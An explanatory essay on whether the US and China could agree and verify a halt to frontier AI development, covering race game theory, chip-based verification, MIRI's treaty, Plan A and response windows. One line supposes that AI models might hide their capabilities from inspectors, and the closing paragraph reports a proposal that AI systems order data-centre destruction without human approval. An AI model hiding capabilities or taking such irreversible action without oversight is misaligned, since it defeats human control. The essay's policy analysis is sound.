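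A safe loss is worth 0 in this example, so C = 2 means that catastrophe is twice as far below losing as losing is below winning. People who think Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction set C at 0, and on these numbers they are right to want to race whatever China does. People who set C at 5 should want to stop if China stops and race if it doesn't, so premise 5 is true for them only when China races.

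A government in the middle range has to guess whether its rival will pause. At C = 3, it should pause if it thinks the chance of that is at least 67%. The threshold falls as the potential catastrophe gets worse, to 38% at C = 5 and 14% at C = 10.

### What moves a state from one range to another

The boundaries move a long way when the assumptions change. Each row below changes one number in the example and leaves the rest alone:

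| Change | Racing is always best if C is below | Pausing is always best if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.96 | 21.7 |
| The loser keeps half the value of a win (W = 0.5) | 0.48 | 10.3 |
| A lone racer wins 70% of the time, not 90% | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk, not 15% | 0.48 | 8.3 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk, not 15% | 7.9 | 75 |

Stopping is easier when the winner gains less, so the doubts that the winner's dominance would last matter here even if they don't refute premise 1. Governments could also reduce that gain on purpose. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by leaving it.

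A lone racer's advantage depends on how much speed a careful developer gives up. The last row implies that if safety research made hasty development less dangerous, a state would have less to fear from racing, and one with C = 5 would move from the middle range into the prisoner's dilemma. Safety research would also make the race less deadly, so it isn't a mistake, but it can't replace an agreement.

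More uncertainty about the technology also favours a pause, because a state has less to gain from sprinting when nobody knows whether a sprint would produce superintelligence. Each sign that superintelligence is close therefore gives states more reason to race for it, even as it gives them more reason to fear it.

A capability gap affects the two states differently. Suppose the front-runner would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice. The front-runner would now join a mutual pause if C were above about 0.2, but the laggard would join only if C were above about 3.7. A pause that preserves the gap offers the laggard only a 20% chance of winning, so the laggard has less to give up by breaking it. This supports the guess that China would want a halt that lets it catch up first. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models how states deploy risky technology, has a more hopeful result for rivals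 that are only moderately hostile. In that case, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it has caught up with the leader.

With a very large gap, the states can end up in Subversion. If the front-runner would win 95% of the time on equal terms and C is 3, it does better by pausing, even while the laggard races. Pausing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 32%, but racing would raise the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to 15%. An American government in that position would have a selfish reason to stop alone, although most estimates of China's lag in 2026 are too short to suggest a gap that large.

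A state's decision to race also depends on how soon it expects AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), compares a normal pace of development with an accelerated one. In each round before AGI arrives, states also earn returns from ordinary AI. If careful development brings better returns and AGI still seems far off, those returns can keep both states at the normal pace. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, a difference in these interim returns counts nine times as much as an equal difference in what AGI would bring, while with a 50% chance the two count equally. A state that expects AGI next year therefore has much less reason to be patient.

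### Whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race

Abraham and colleagues' basic model gives a simple test to distinguish the two dilemmas. Let A be the value of getting AGI first and B the value of getting it second. Let x be the chance that a state at the normal pace still beats an accelerating rival, and c the expected harm to each state from the risks that acceleration creates. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and in a trust dilemma if it is less than c. If A − B were 100 and x were 10%, the boundary would be at c = 40.

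The August 2026 blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a game in which nobody builds superintelligence if both states pause. If building it alone carries a probability p of doom, racing against a state that has stopped pays only if p is below V/(V + D), where V is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be, both compared with the present. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". That figure would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

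How bad losing would be doesn't affect this boundary, because a state can't lose a race that its rival has left. It does affect the boundary in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a pause there only slows both states and one of them eventually wins. A state that would rather keep today's balance of power than take an even chance of winning or losing should therefore prefer a lasting ban to a pause that ends with a winner.

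Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the best formal case on the other side. Suppose a powerful AI is worth V to the world, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. The state that deploys it gets a share 1 − S of the value and the other gets S. A failure costs each of them D. Their payoffs are:

- for the state that deploys first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
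- for the state that follows, SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state will deploy as soon as V passes I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. A worse catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where states deploy AI even though they expect to be worse off for it. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, whereas holding back in Tan's race gives no protection.

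The same cancellation happens in the worked example if a lone racer always wins. Against a racing rival, pausing then yields −0.15C and racing yields 0.425 − 0.15C, so racing is better by 0.425 whatever C is. This means no value of C is high enough that a state should stop regardless of what its rival does. But both states would still keep to a mutual pause if C is above about 2.3, because against a rival that pauses, racing yields 0.85 − 0.15C and pausing yields 0.5. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, which amounts to assuming the strong form of premise 3, that China would not stop on any terms.

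The risks also cancel out only if the first deployment ends the race. If the loser carried on and its AI could also cause a catastrophe, two racers with independent 15% risks would together create a 28% risk. A state that stopped would cut this to 15% even if its rival continued. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take less care when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each state's own efforts then protect it less.

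Tan's second argument doesn't depend on the costs being equal. A state that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium is D multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of success. A government that gave its own developers an 80% chance of keeping control and the rival's a 60% chance would add 0.2D to the value of winning, so the more it feared a catastrophe, the harder it would race. Some American companies and officials justify what they do with reasoning much like this. Sharing safety methods would reduce the premium by narrowing the difference.

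The danger can therefore make a state more or less likely to race. It discourages a state that expects its rival to stop, makes no difference to one that is sure of being beaten if it pauses, and encourages one that trusts only itself. A state also needs to be confident of winning before it breaks an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about chips that could help enforce an agreement, considers a case in which winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. In that case, a state should keep the agreement unless it thinks it has more than a 74% chance of winning by breaking it.

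Even in a trust dilemma, two countries may keep racing, because mutual racing is also stable, including in Gan's model of a monitored pause. The United States and China are already competing, so somebody has to persuade both to change course at about the same time.

### Slowing down as a third choice

Roussel and colleagues allow only racing and pausing, although most 2026 proposals were for something in between. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a racing firm. While the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

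They find three ranges of risk, much like those in the worked example. If the risk is low, firms can't sustain pacing. If it is high, pacing is stable but permanent racing by both firms no longer is. In between, pacing and permanent racing are both stable. The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research compared with full-speed development, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

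The lower boundary is what both firms give up by slowing together, and the upper boundary is what a firm gives up by slowing while its rival races on. The more intense the rivalry, the further apart the boundaries are, and the more the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because firms that keep pace with it can then move faster. This makes cooperation easier in this model, whereas in the worked example lowering the risk from racing made cooperation harder. Safety research may therefore discourage racing if it lets careful developers go faster, but encourage racing if it makes hasty developers safer.

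Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues. If a firm can hide its best model for a while before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. At middling levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. The two results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so knowing about a rival can only tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so each knows that abandoning the slower pace would start a race. Openness is therefore most useful to states that have already agreed to slow down, and may harm those that haven't.

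### Whose beliefs count

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker with one set of values. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that in practice, military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders in the same government understand the uncertainties differently. The outcome depends on which of them decides. Roussel and colleagues add that American presidents also compete at home, in elections every four years, and that a choice that helps win an election may hurt the country later.

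Leaders also have personal stakes. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that, for an individual, reaching superintelligence soon could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. An ageing leader who believed this might value winning, or at least hurrying, far more than the country did. The author replied that government leaders mostly don't think this way yet, though the heads of AI companies might.

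The choice depends mostly on how dangerous leaders believe racing is, whether or not they are right. In the worked example, a leader who thought racing carried a 1% risk instead of 15% would race against a paused rival unless C were above about 43. A leader who thought there was no risk would race at any value of C. Trump took roughly that position when he called the danger a "hoax". The true risk would be the same for everyone, and a leader who underestimated it would race in some cases where a better-informed one would stop.

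The two governments also have to agree more closely than the models assume. Suppose both put C at 5, but one thinks the risk of racing is 15% and the other thinks it is 1%. The sceptical government races whatever the other does, and the worried one, expecting this, does better to race too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent a mutual pause, and a government that merely suspects the other of being sceptical may also race. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues want the two countries to have common knowledge of the risk, meaning that each believes in it and knows that the other does. Even if both governments took the danger seriously, they might not agree on a limit, since Rendall and colleagues expect people who are trying to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe.

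Roussel and colleagues think that beliefs have been moving towards a pause. They cite the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, and the government institutes for AI safety that followed. These are good evidence that officials pay more attention to the risk than they used to, but weaker evidence about the beliefs of the few people who could order a halt, and declarations require little of those who sign them.

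Tan doubts that even an accident would help, because a disaster that falls short of extinction leaves the prize for winning as large as before. That follows if everyone already knows the risk, but an accident can also change how large people believe the risk to be. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have changed this belief at some AI companies, though they paused training for only weeks. A government might respond to a similar shock by stopping, or it might conclude that it had to control the technology before its rival did.

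## Whether a halt could be verified

A government that would stop if its rival did needs a way to find out whether the rival has stopped. Premise 4 of the argument from China is that nobody could check and enforce an agreement to stop in time. Checking, or verification, comes first, because a state can't respond to cheating it hasn't noticed.

### Why the proposals count chips

Developers need algorithms, data and compute to build AI. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, and a researcher can take a new training method abroad by remembering it. Compute is the easiest of the three to find and count, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that a state can prevent others from getting chips.

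OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and a single frontier model might need millions by 2030, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Few companies can make these chips, so inspectors would have only a few factories to watch. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about one of the proposals described below, lists Nvidia and Huawei as examples of designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as examples of manufacturers.

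*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, divides verification into four questions: whether each state has declared all its large data centres, whether each data centre has declared everything its chips do, whether those declarations are true, and whether the declared work obeys the rules. A state needs to defeat only one of these checks to cheat undetected.

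### Finding the chips

The simplest method is a declared inventory. Owners report how many chips they have and where, and inspectors compare the reports with the manufacturers' sales records. This should work well for new chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory, but it works less well for chips that disappeared before the agreement began. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that chip smugglers who had been warned of an inspection had deceived the inspectors. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip isn't in China. That would show which chips had gone missing, but not where they were.

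States can also search for data centres without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite images, heat, electricity use, customs records and tips from insiders. Intelligence agencies can already use all of these methods, which work best on big sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's public map of American data centres can miss those that use less than 100 megawatts, and its estimates of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two. A 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Intelligence agencies have better tools than a research institute, but missing a site of that size would still be a serious gap in verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite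 Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several.

Inspectors on the ground can answer questions that satellite images can't. They can count chips, look at the wiring and confirm that a suspicious building is an ordinary warehouse. Governments already inspect one another's nuclear sites, so this needs no new technology, but it requires the host's consent. Inspectors also can't visit a site that nobody suspects, and they can't learn what chips are doing by counting them.

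### Checking what the chips do

Most proposals would let people keep using existing AI, so inspectors would have to distinguish a data centre running an old model from one training a new model. The two can look the same from outside.

**Security features in chips.** A chip could keep a record of its own work for inspectors to analyse. Some of the necessary features are already common, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually give inspectors the most detailed view, but no version is yet secure enough for rivals to rely on. The United States and China would each have to trust features designed by the other's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei. A hidden flaw could make false records look genuine. Owners might also have to replace older chips altogether.

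**Network taps.** A tap is a separate device that intercepts the data on a cable, so it can work with chips that neither side trusts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a design from Oxford, puts taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world:

1. Each tap computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the data that pass through. Any change to the data would change the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the data from the fingerprint alone.
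2. The data centre keeps the data themselves.
3. An auditor later picks some of the fingerprints and demands the matching data.
4. The data go to a secure facility, which checks them against the rules without revealing them to the auditor.

The facility could, for example, run the declared model on a recorded question and see whether it produced the recorded answer. It would need to check only a small random sample. If it checked one answer in 1,000, a cheat who disguised 1,000 pieces of forbidden work as answers would have a 37% chance of escaping notice, and one who disguised 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance.

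The design aims to keep the results of any secret training inside the building. A cheat might still smuggle information out through tiny variations in the electrical signal, which fingerprints don't record, so the design includes a gateway device that erases those variations. Taps on the outer cables don't cover undeclared data centres.

Power meters and similar instruments can show how hard the chips in a building are working. Inspectors repeat part of the declared work on chips they trust, estimate how much power all of it should have used, and compare the estimate with the readings. Readings well above the estimate suggest undeclared work. The estimates have to be very accurate, because if inspectors can't account for 5% of the activity at a site with 100,000 chips, the owner could be secretly using the equivalent of 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues list estimates this accurate among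 the unsolved problems, along with detecting code written to fool inspectors when they repeat the work.

**A mutually trusted data centre.** Taps and sensors both produce confidential data that somebody must analyse, and neither country would send its data to the other's computers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, therefore proposes a data centre that both sides have examined closely enough to trust, possibly in a neutral country. It would run the checks and release only the results. Nobody has built one, and it couldn't find hidden chips or detect tampering with the taps.

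### Asking the people

A large secret project needs engineers, and some of them may talk. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can expose violations of any kind, including secret research that uses few chips. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready. A whistleblower programme mainly needs a safe way to report and a reward or refuge for people who use it.

Whether insiders would expose a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each of 500 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. But a government would choose loyal people, watch them closely and, if it was ruthless enough, threaten their families. With 20 employees and a 0.1% chance each, the chance of a report falls to 2%. Interviewers might catch inconsistencies, and better lie detectors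 could help, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

### How long it would take to get ready

Harack and colleagues rate whether states could verify several kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort. For rules on what data centres compute, they answer "no" for now and "yes" after five years. Elsewhere they say verification could be possible "within a few years". They base this conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They call for major investment in research and in installing equipment.

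Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect that cheaters could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. They want governments to fund pilot programmes and hire teams to try to defeat the equipment. This testing matters because a system that works when everyone cooperates may fail against a state that has spent years looking for its weaknesses.

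Other estimates are more optimistic. In July 2026, *Introducing Plan A* estimated that the monitoring technology was one to two years away. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that inspectors could add to existing chips, in principle using parts already on sale, as long as guards and inspectors prevented tampering. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The initial cost is less than a fifth of what Alibaba alone has promised to spend on AI, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

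Premise 4 is therefore mostly right about a halt that begins tomorrow and leaves the data centres running. It is much weaker for a halt in the early 2030s, provided governments start preparing now. A cruder halt, in which both countries switched off their largest training sites, would be easier to verify even today. Inspectors could confirm it with power meters and by walking through the buildings, although customers would lose any services that ran there.

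### MIRI's draft agreement

In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025, the main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², they may do as they like.

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as many, on Epoch AI's estimate. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and too high a limit could be disastrous.

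A low limit also gives inspectors some warning, because a cheat could be well over it and still be a long way from the frontier. If an H100 can do 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is optimistic, a thousand hidden H100s would break the limit in 12 days but would need about 16 years to do as much computation as was used to train Grok 4.

To enforce the limits, members would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and surprise inspections. They would then gather the chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check that owners used them only for permitted work. Members would also track each new chip from the factory.

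Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, including some work on algorithms. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Each of the two countries could also gather evidence independently of that body. Other powerful states could join the Council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

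The halt might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that advances in AI could make it less so. They also offer a version that starts with modest steps and adds the rest in stages.

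### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, the American government does what the project advises, while China behaves as the writers think it really would. Kokotajlo gives a scenario like this a 5–20% chance of happening.

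The main steps are:

- **2029.** A new American administration agrees a deal with China. Both countries declare their compute, and all new training stops while they negotiate the details.
- **Early 2030s.** Companies start training again under a limit on capability, which the two countries raise together.
- **About 2035.** Development almost stops when AI matches the best human experts at nearly all tasks. Researchers use these systems to work on alignment.
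- **2040.** Development of superintelligence restarts, if researchers have solved the problem. If they haven't, the pause can continue indefinitely.

The first pause would probably rely on "inference-only verification", according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. One way to allow inference (running a finished model) but obstruct training is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. A model that answers questions sends out little more than text, but chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging huge sets of adjustments to its parameters. At one byte for each of a trillion parameters, a single set would take more than a day to send at 10 megabytes per second. Developers could exchange adjustments less often or compress them, so the limit would slow training rather than prevent it.

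The two countries would then move nearly all chips to audited data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible because about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarizes the rules for everyone else. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

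The most unusual part of Plan A is "total research transparency". AI companies would publish their algorithms and how they train their models, or as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*, "everything but the model weights". The weights, which are the parameters that would let anyone run the finished model, would stay private, as would customers' conversations. Sharing this research would let rivals spot dangerous work, and companies would gain less from racing to find better algorithms because they would have to share them.

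Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he may regret that little of importance happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks Washington would be more likely to get a deal if it already had a good version of the rules in force at home. That would also help with verification, because engineers could test the equipment on willing American data centres before Washington asked China to accept it.

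### Where the two designs differ

MIRI's treaty bans training above a fixed size, which inspectors can check by measuring compute. Plan A's limit rises over time and depends on a model's capabilities, which developers or the models themselves might hide. Plan A is therefore harder to verify, except during its first pause. To make this easier, Plan A would make the research public, so that inspectors know much more about what they are looking at.

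Their timetables differ because they disagree about what AI can contribute to safety. The AI Futures Project wants expert-level AI to help solve alignment, and it fears that a longer halt would collapse before people solved alignment alone. MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but that Soares prefers a full shutdown because he expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers.

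MIRI's treaty is also much clearer than Plan A about who would be in charge. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched. If one country disliked another's research, the plan says, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it", which *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as the main way the rules get decided. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no actual procedure for making decisions. This objection is serious because a country that wants to keep using a dangerous method could block a ban by refusing to agree to it. MIRI's Council could deadlock too, but the treaty's limits would stay in place until its members agreed to change them.

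### Chips that nobody declares

Neither design would find every chip. Smugglers may have taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of about 140,000, according to a working paper from CNAS. If all 140,000 were as fast as H100s and belonged to one project, that project could match the computing used to train Grok 4 in about six weeks. The chips probably went to many buyers, and gathering them in one place would risk attracting attention, but a government that wanted a secret reserve could start with some of them.

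The 1.5% of chips that Plan A expects to miss would be a similar number, at 150,000 for every 10 million in the world. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

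A secret project's prospects also depend on what everyone else is doing. Under Plan A, legal AI keeps improving until about 2035, so a project with a small share of the world's chips falls further behind, although it can read the published research. Under MIRI's treaty, the project gets much less outside help, but legal AI stops improving, so the project can take as long as it needs to overtake it. Both designs would stop a hidden stock of chips from growing much, because inspectors would control new chip production.

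### When training needs fewer chips

Algorithms that need less compute are a bigger long-term problem than smuggling, because they make every chip that inspectors miss more dangerous. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves each year, a model as good as Grok 4 could be trained within MIRI's upper limit after nine years, even if inspectors enforced the limit perfectly. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, it would take less than six years.

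Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few such machines.

Chip controls somewhat slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. One person who worked on the Plan A project thinks that tight limits on the chip supply could in many cases delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years without a ban on algorithmic research. Plan A instead lets the supply grow quickly and tries to limit algorithmic progress. That makes an unexpected breakthrough more dangerous, because there would be far more chips to use it on.

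### Policing research

Some restriction on research therefore looks hard to avoid if a halt has to last decades, and it would be the hardest part to verify. A mathematician can work on a new idea without a data centre, and the same idea might make a medical model cheaper and a dangerous one possible. The AI Futures Project describes a full shutdown in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, doubts that a taboo would be enough. It predicts "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", and more conflict than cloning has caused, because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be less clear.

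A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to go further and punish researchers who spread advances in machine learning, as they punish people who reveal nuclear secrets. One of the plan's writers replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if there were the political will. Another commenter saw a problem with having officials from both countries watch each other's laboratories. If someone discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would learn of it and each could use it in secret.

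A research ban that kept companies from hiring thousands of people to improve algorithms, and kept conferences from spreading the results, would slow progress even if some scientists carried on privately. The ban could not assure a government that its rival had no secret team, so such a team's access to chips would still matter.

### Secrets that inspectors might learn

Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also see things worth stealing. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements. A tap that reads a data centre's traffic could expose a company's algorithms, its customers' messages or a military plan. The United States would worry most about its algorithms, since it is ahead, while China would worry that inspectors were choosing targets for sabotage.

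Fingerprints and trusted data centres could reduce what inspectors learn. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which confidential data never leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form. Plan A would remove part of the problem by publishing the algorithms, but American companies would then lose one of their main advantages over Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project expects the American companies to oppose the plan strongly.

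Military computers would be harder to verify. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. An exemption would create an obvious place to hide forbidden training, while full inspection would require each side to let the other into some of its most sensitive buildings. Verifying a halt would reveal less than verifying detailed rules, because inspectors would need to know only that nobody is training a large model, not what existing models are doing. Both governments would still have to trust equipment that their rival had helped to design, and neither is likely to do so before its own engineers have spent a long time trying to break it. The engineers could begin this testing without an agreement to halt. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification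 measures.

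## How long a halt could last, and when it would come too late

Detecting that a rival has secretly resumed frontier development helps only if a government can respond before the rival's work becomes decisive. The second half of premise 4 concerns the time available to respond, called the response window. This window could shrink during a halt until neither side wanted to keep the agreement. A halt could also begin too late, after an irreversible change.

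### Why the response window shrinks

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how the window changes while both countries keep to a halt. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops.

Both countries keep adding chips during the halt, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that waits two years before cheating has sixteen times as much compute as at the start, so it would catch the leader in 5.74 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models would look the same as on the day they signed.

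A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back to racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching it in time. They have to work harder to keep that chance at 32% as the window shrinks, and each country pays for it:

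| Month of the halt | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. The cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the halt. That date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

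| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never start |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | They never start |

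Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous, and so more valuable to both sides.

The inputs to this model are assumptions. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The result that the window shrinks while compute grows is much more reliable than any of the dates. The example also counts a follower as having won once it passes the halted leader. In the same model, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If winning means building that AI first, the follower gains much less by cheating.

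The example is also optimistic because a 32% chance of detection leaves a country that cheats with a 68% chance of success. That risk of being caught is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but few governments would feel safe relying on it. On Gan's figures, cutting the chance that cheating succeeds to 10% would cost each country 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what it gains by cooperating.

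Even a halt that ended after two years could be worth having. In Gan's model, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a two-year mutual halt with continued safety research cuts that risk to 7%. That holds only if the first country to finish can prevent the other from causing a catastrophe. If it can't, the risk after a two-year halt is still 79%.

### What this means for Plan A

Plan A's main pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040, over three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. But compute quadruples every year in Gan's example, and it grows more slowly in Plan A. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project expects compute to grow by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2 a year after 2034. Under Gan's equations, cooperation would last a little over five years with growth in the middle of that range, and about three and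 a half years at the fast end.

Plan A would also narrow the gap between China and the United States, which shortens the window for cooperation. If two countries are equal and 12 months of full-speed progress would give a decisive lead, cooperation would end after about 12 months by Gan's formula. With the slower growth in compute, it would end after about 31 months, roughly halfway through the pause. Plan A could therefore pass Gan's test, but only if compute grows slowly and there is either cheap monitoring or a better deterrent than the threat to restart.

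### Dry tinder

Forethought, a research organisation, worries that if Plan A collapsed, an intelligence explosion would be much faster than it would have been without the plan, because the plan holds back better algorithms while letting chips accumulate. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would therefore take about two weeks if the plan collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

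Unused knowledge would accumulate too. Plan A requires companies to publish new algorithms, including those that governments consider too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to do this, and each would have a reason to act before the others did.

How much harm a failed Plan A would do depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the failed deal would have created the danger.

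### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's remedy is to let each country destroy the other's chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted permission to run. A country that broke the deal would lose the compute it needed to win.

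Forethought doubts that governments could enforce a halt by destroying data centres. If an intelligence explosion took only days, they would have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres within hours. The violator could meanwhile copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place, which would give it a head start when everyone rebuilt.

The bigger problem is whether the other country would carry out its threat. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking, but this threat requires a country to attack even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly replace what it had lost. By the 2030s that could mean destroying most of the cheat's economy. A president who doubted the danger, or took a few days to decide, might choose to race instead.

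Forethought suggests that AI systems could make the decision without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone could stop it.

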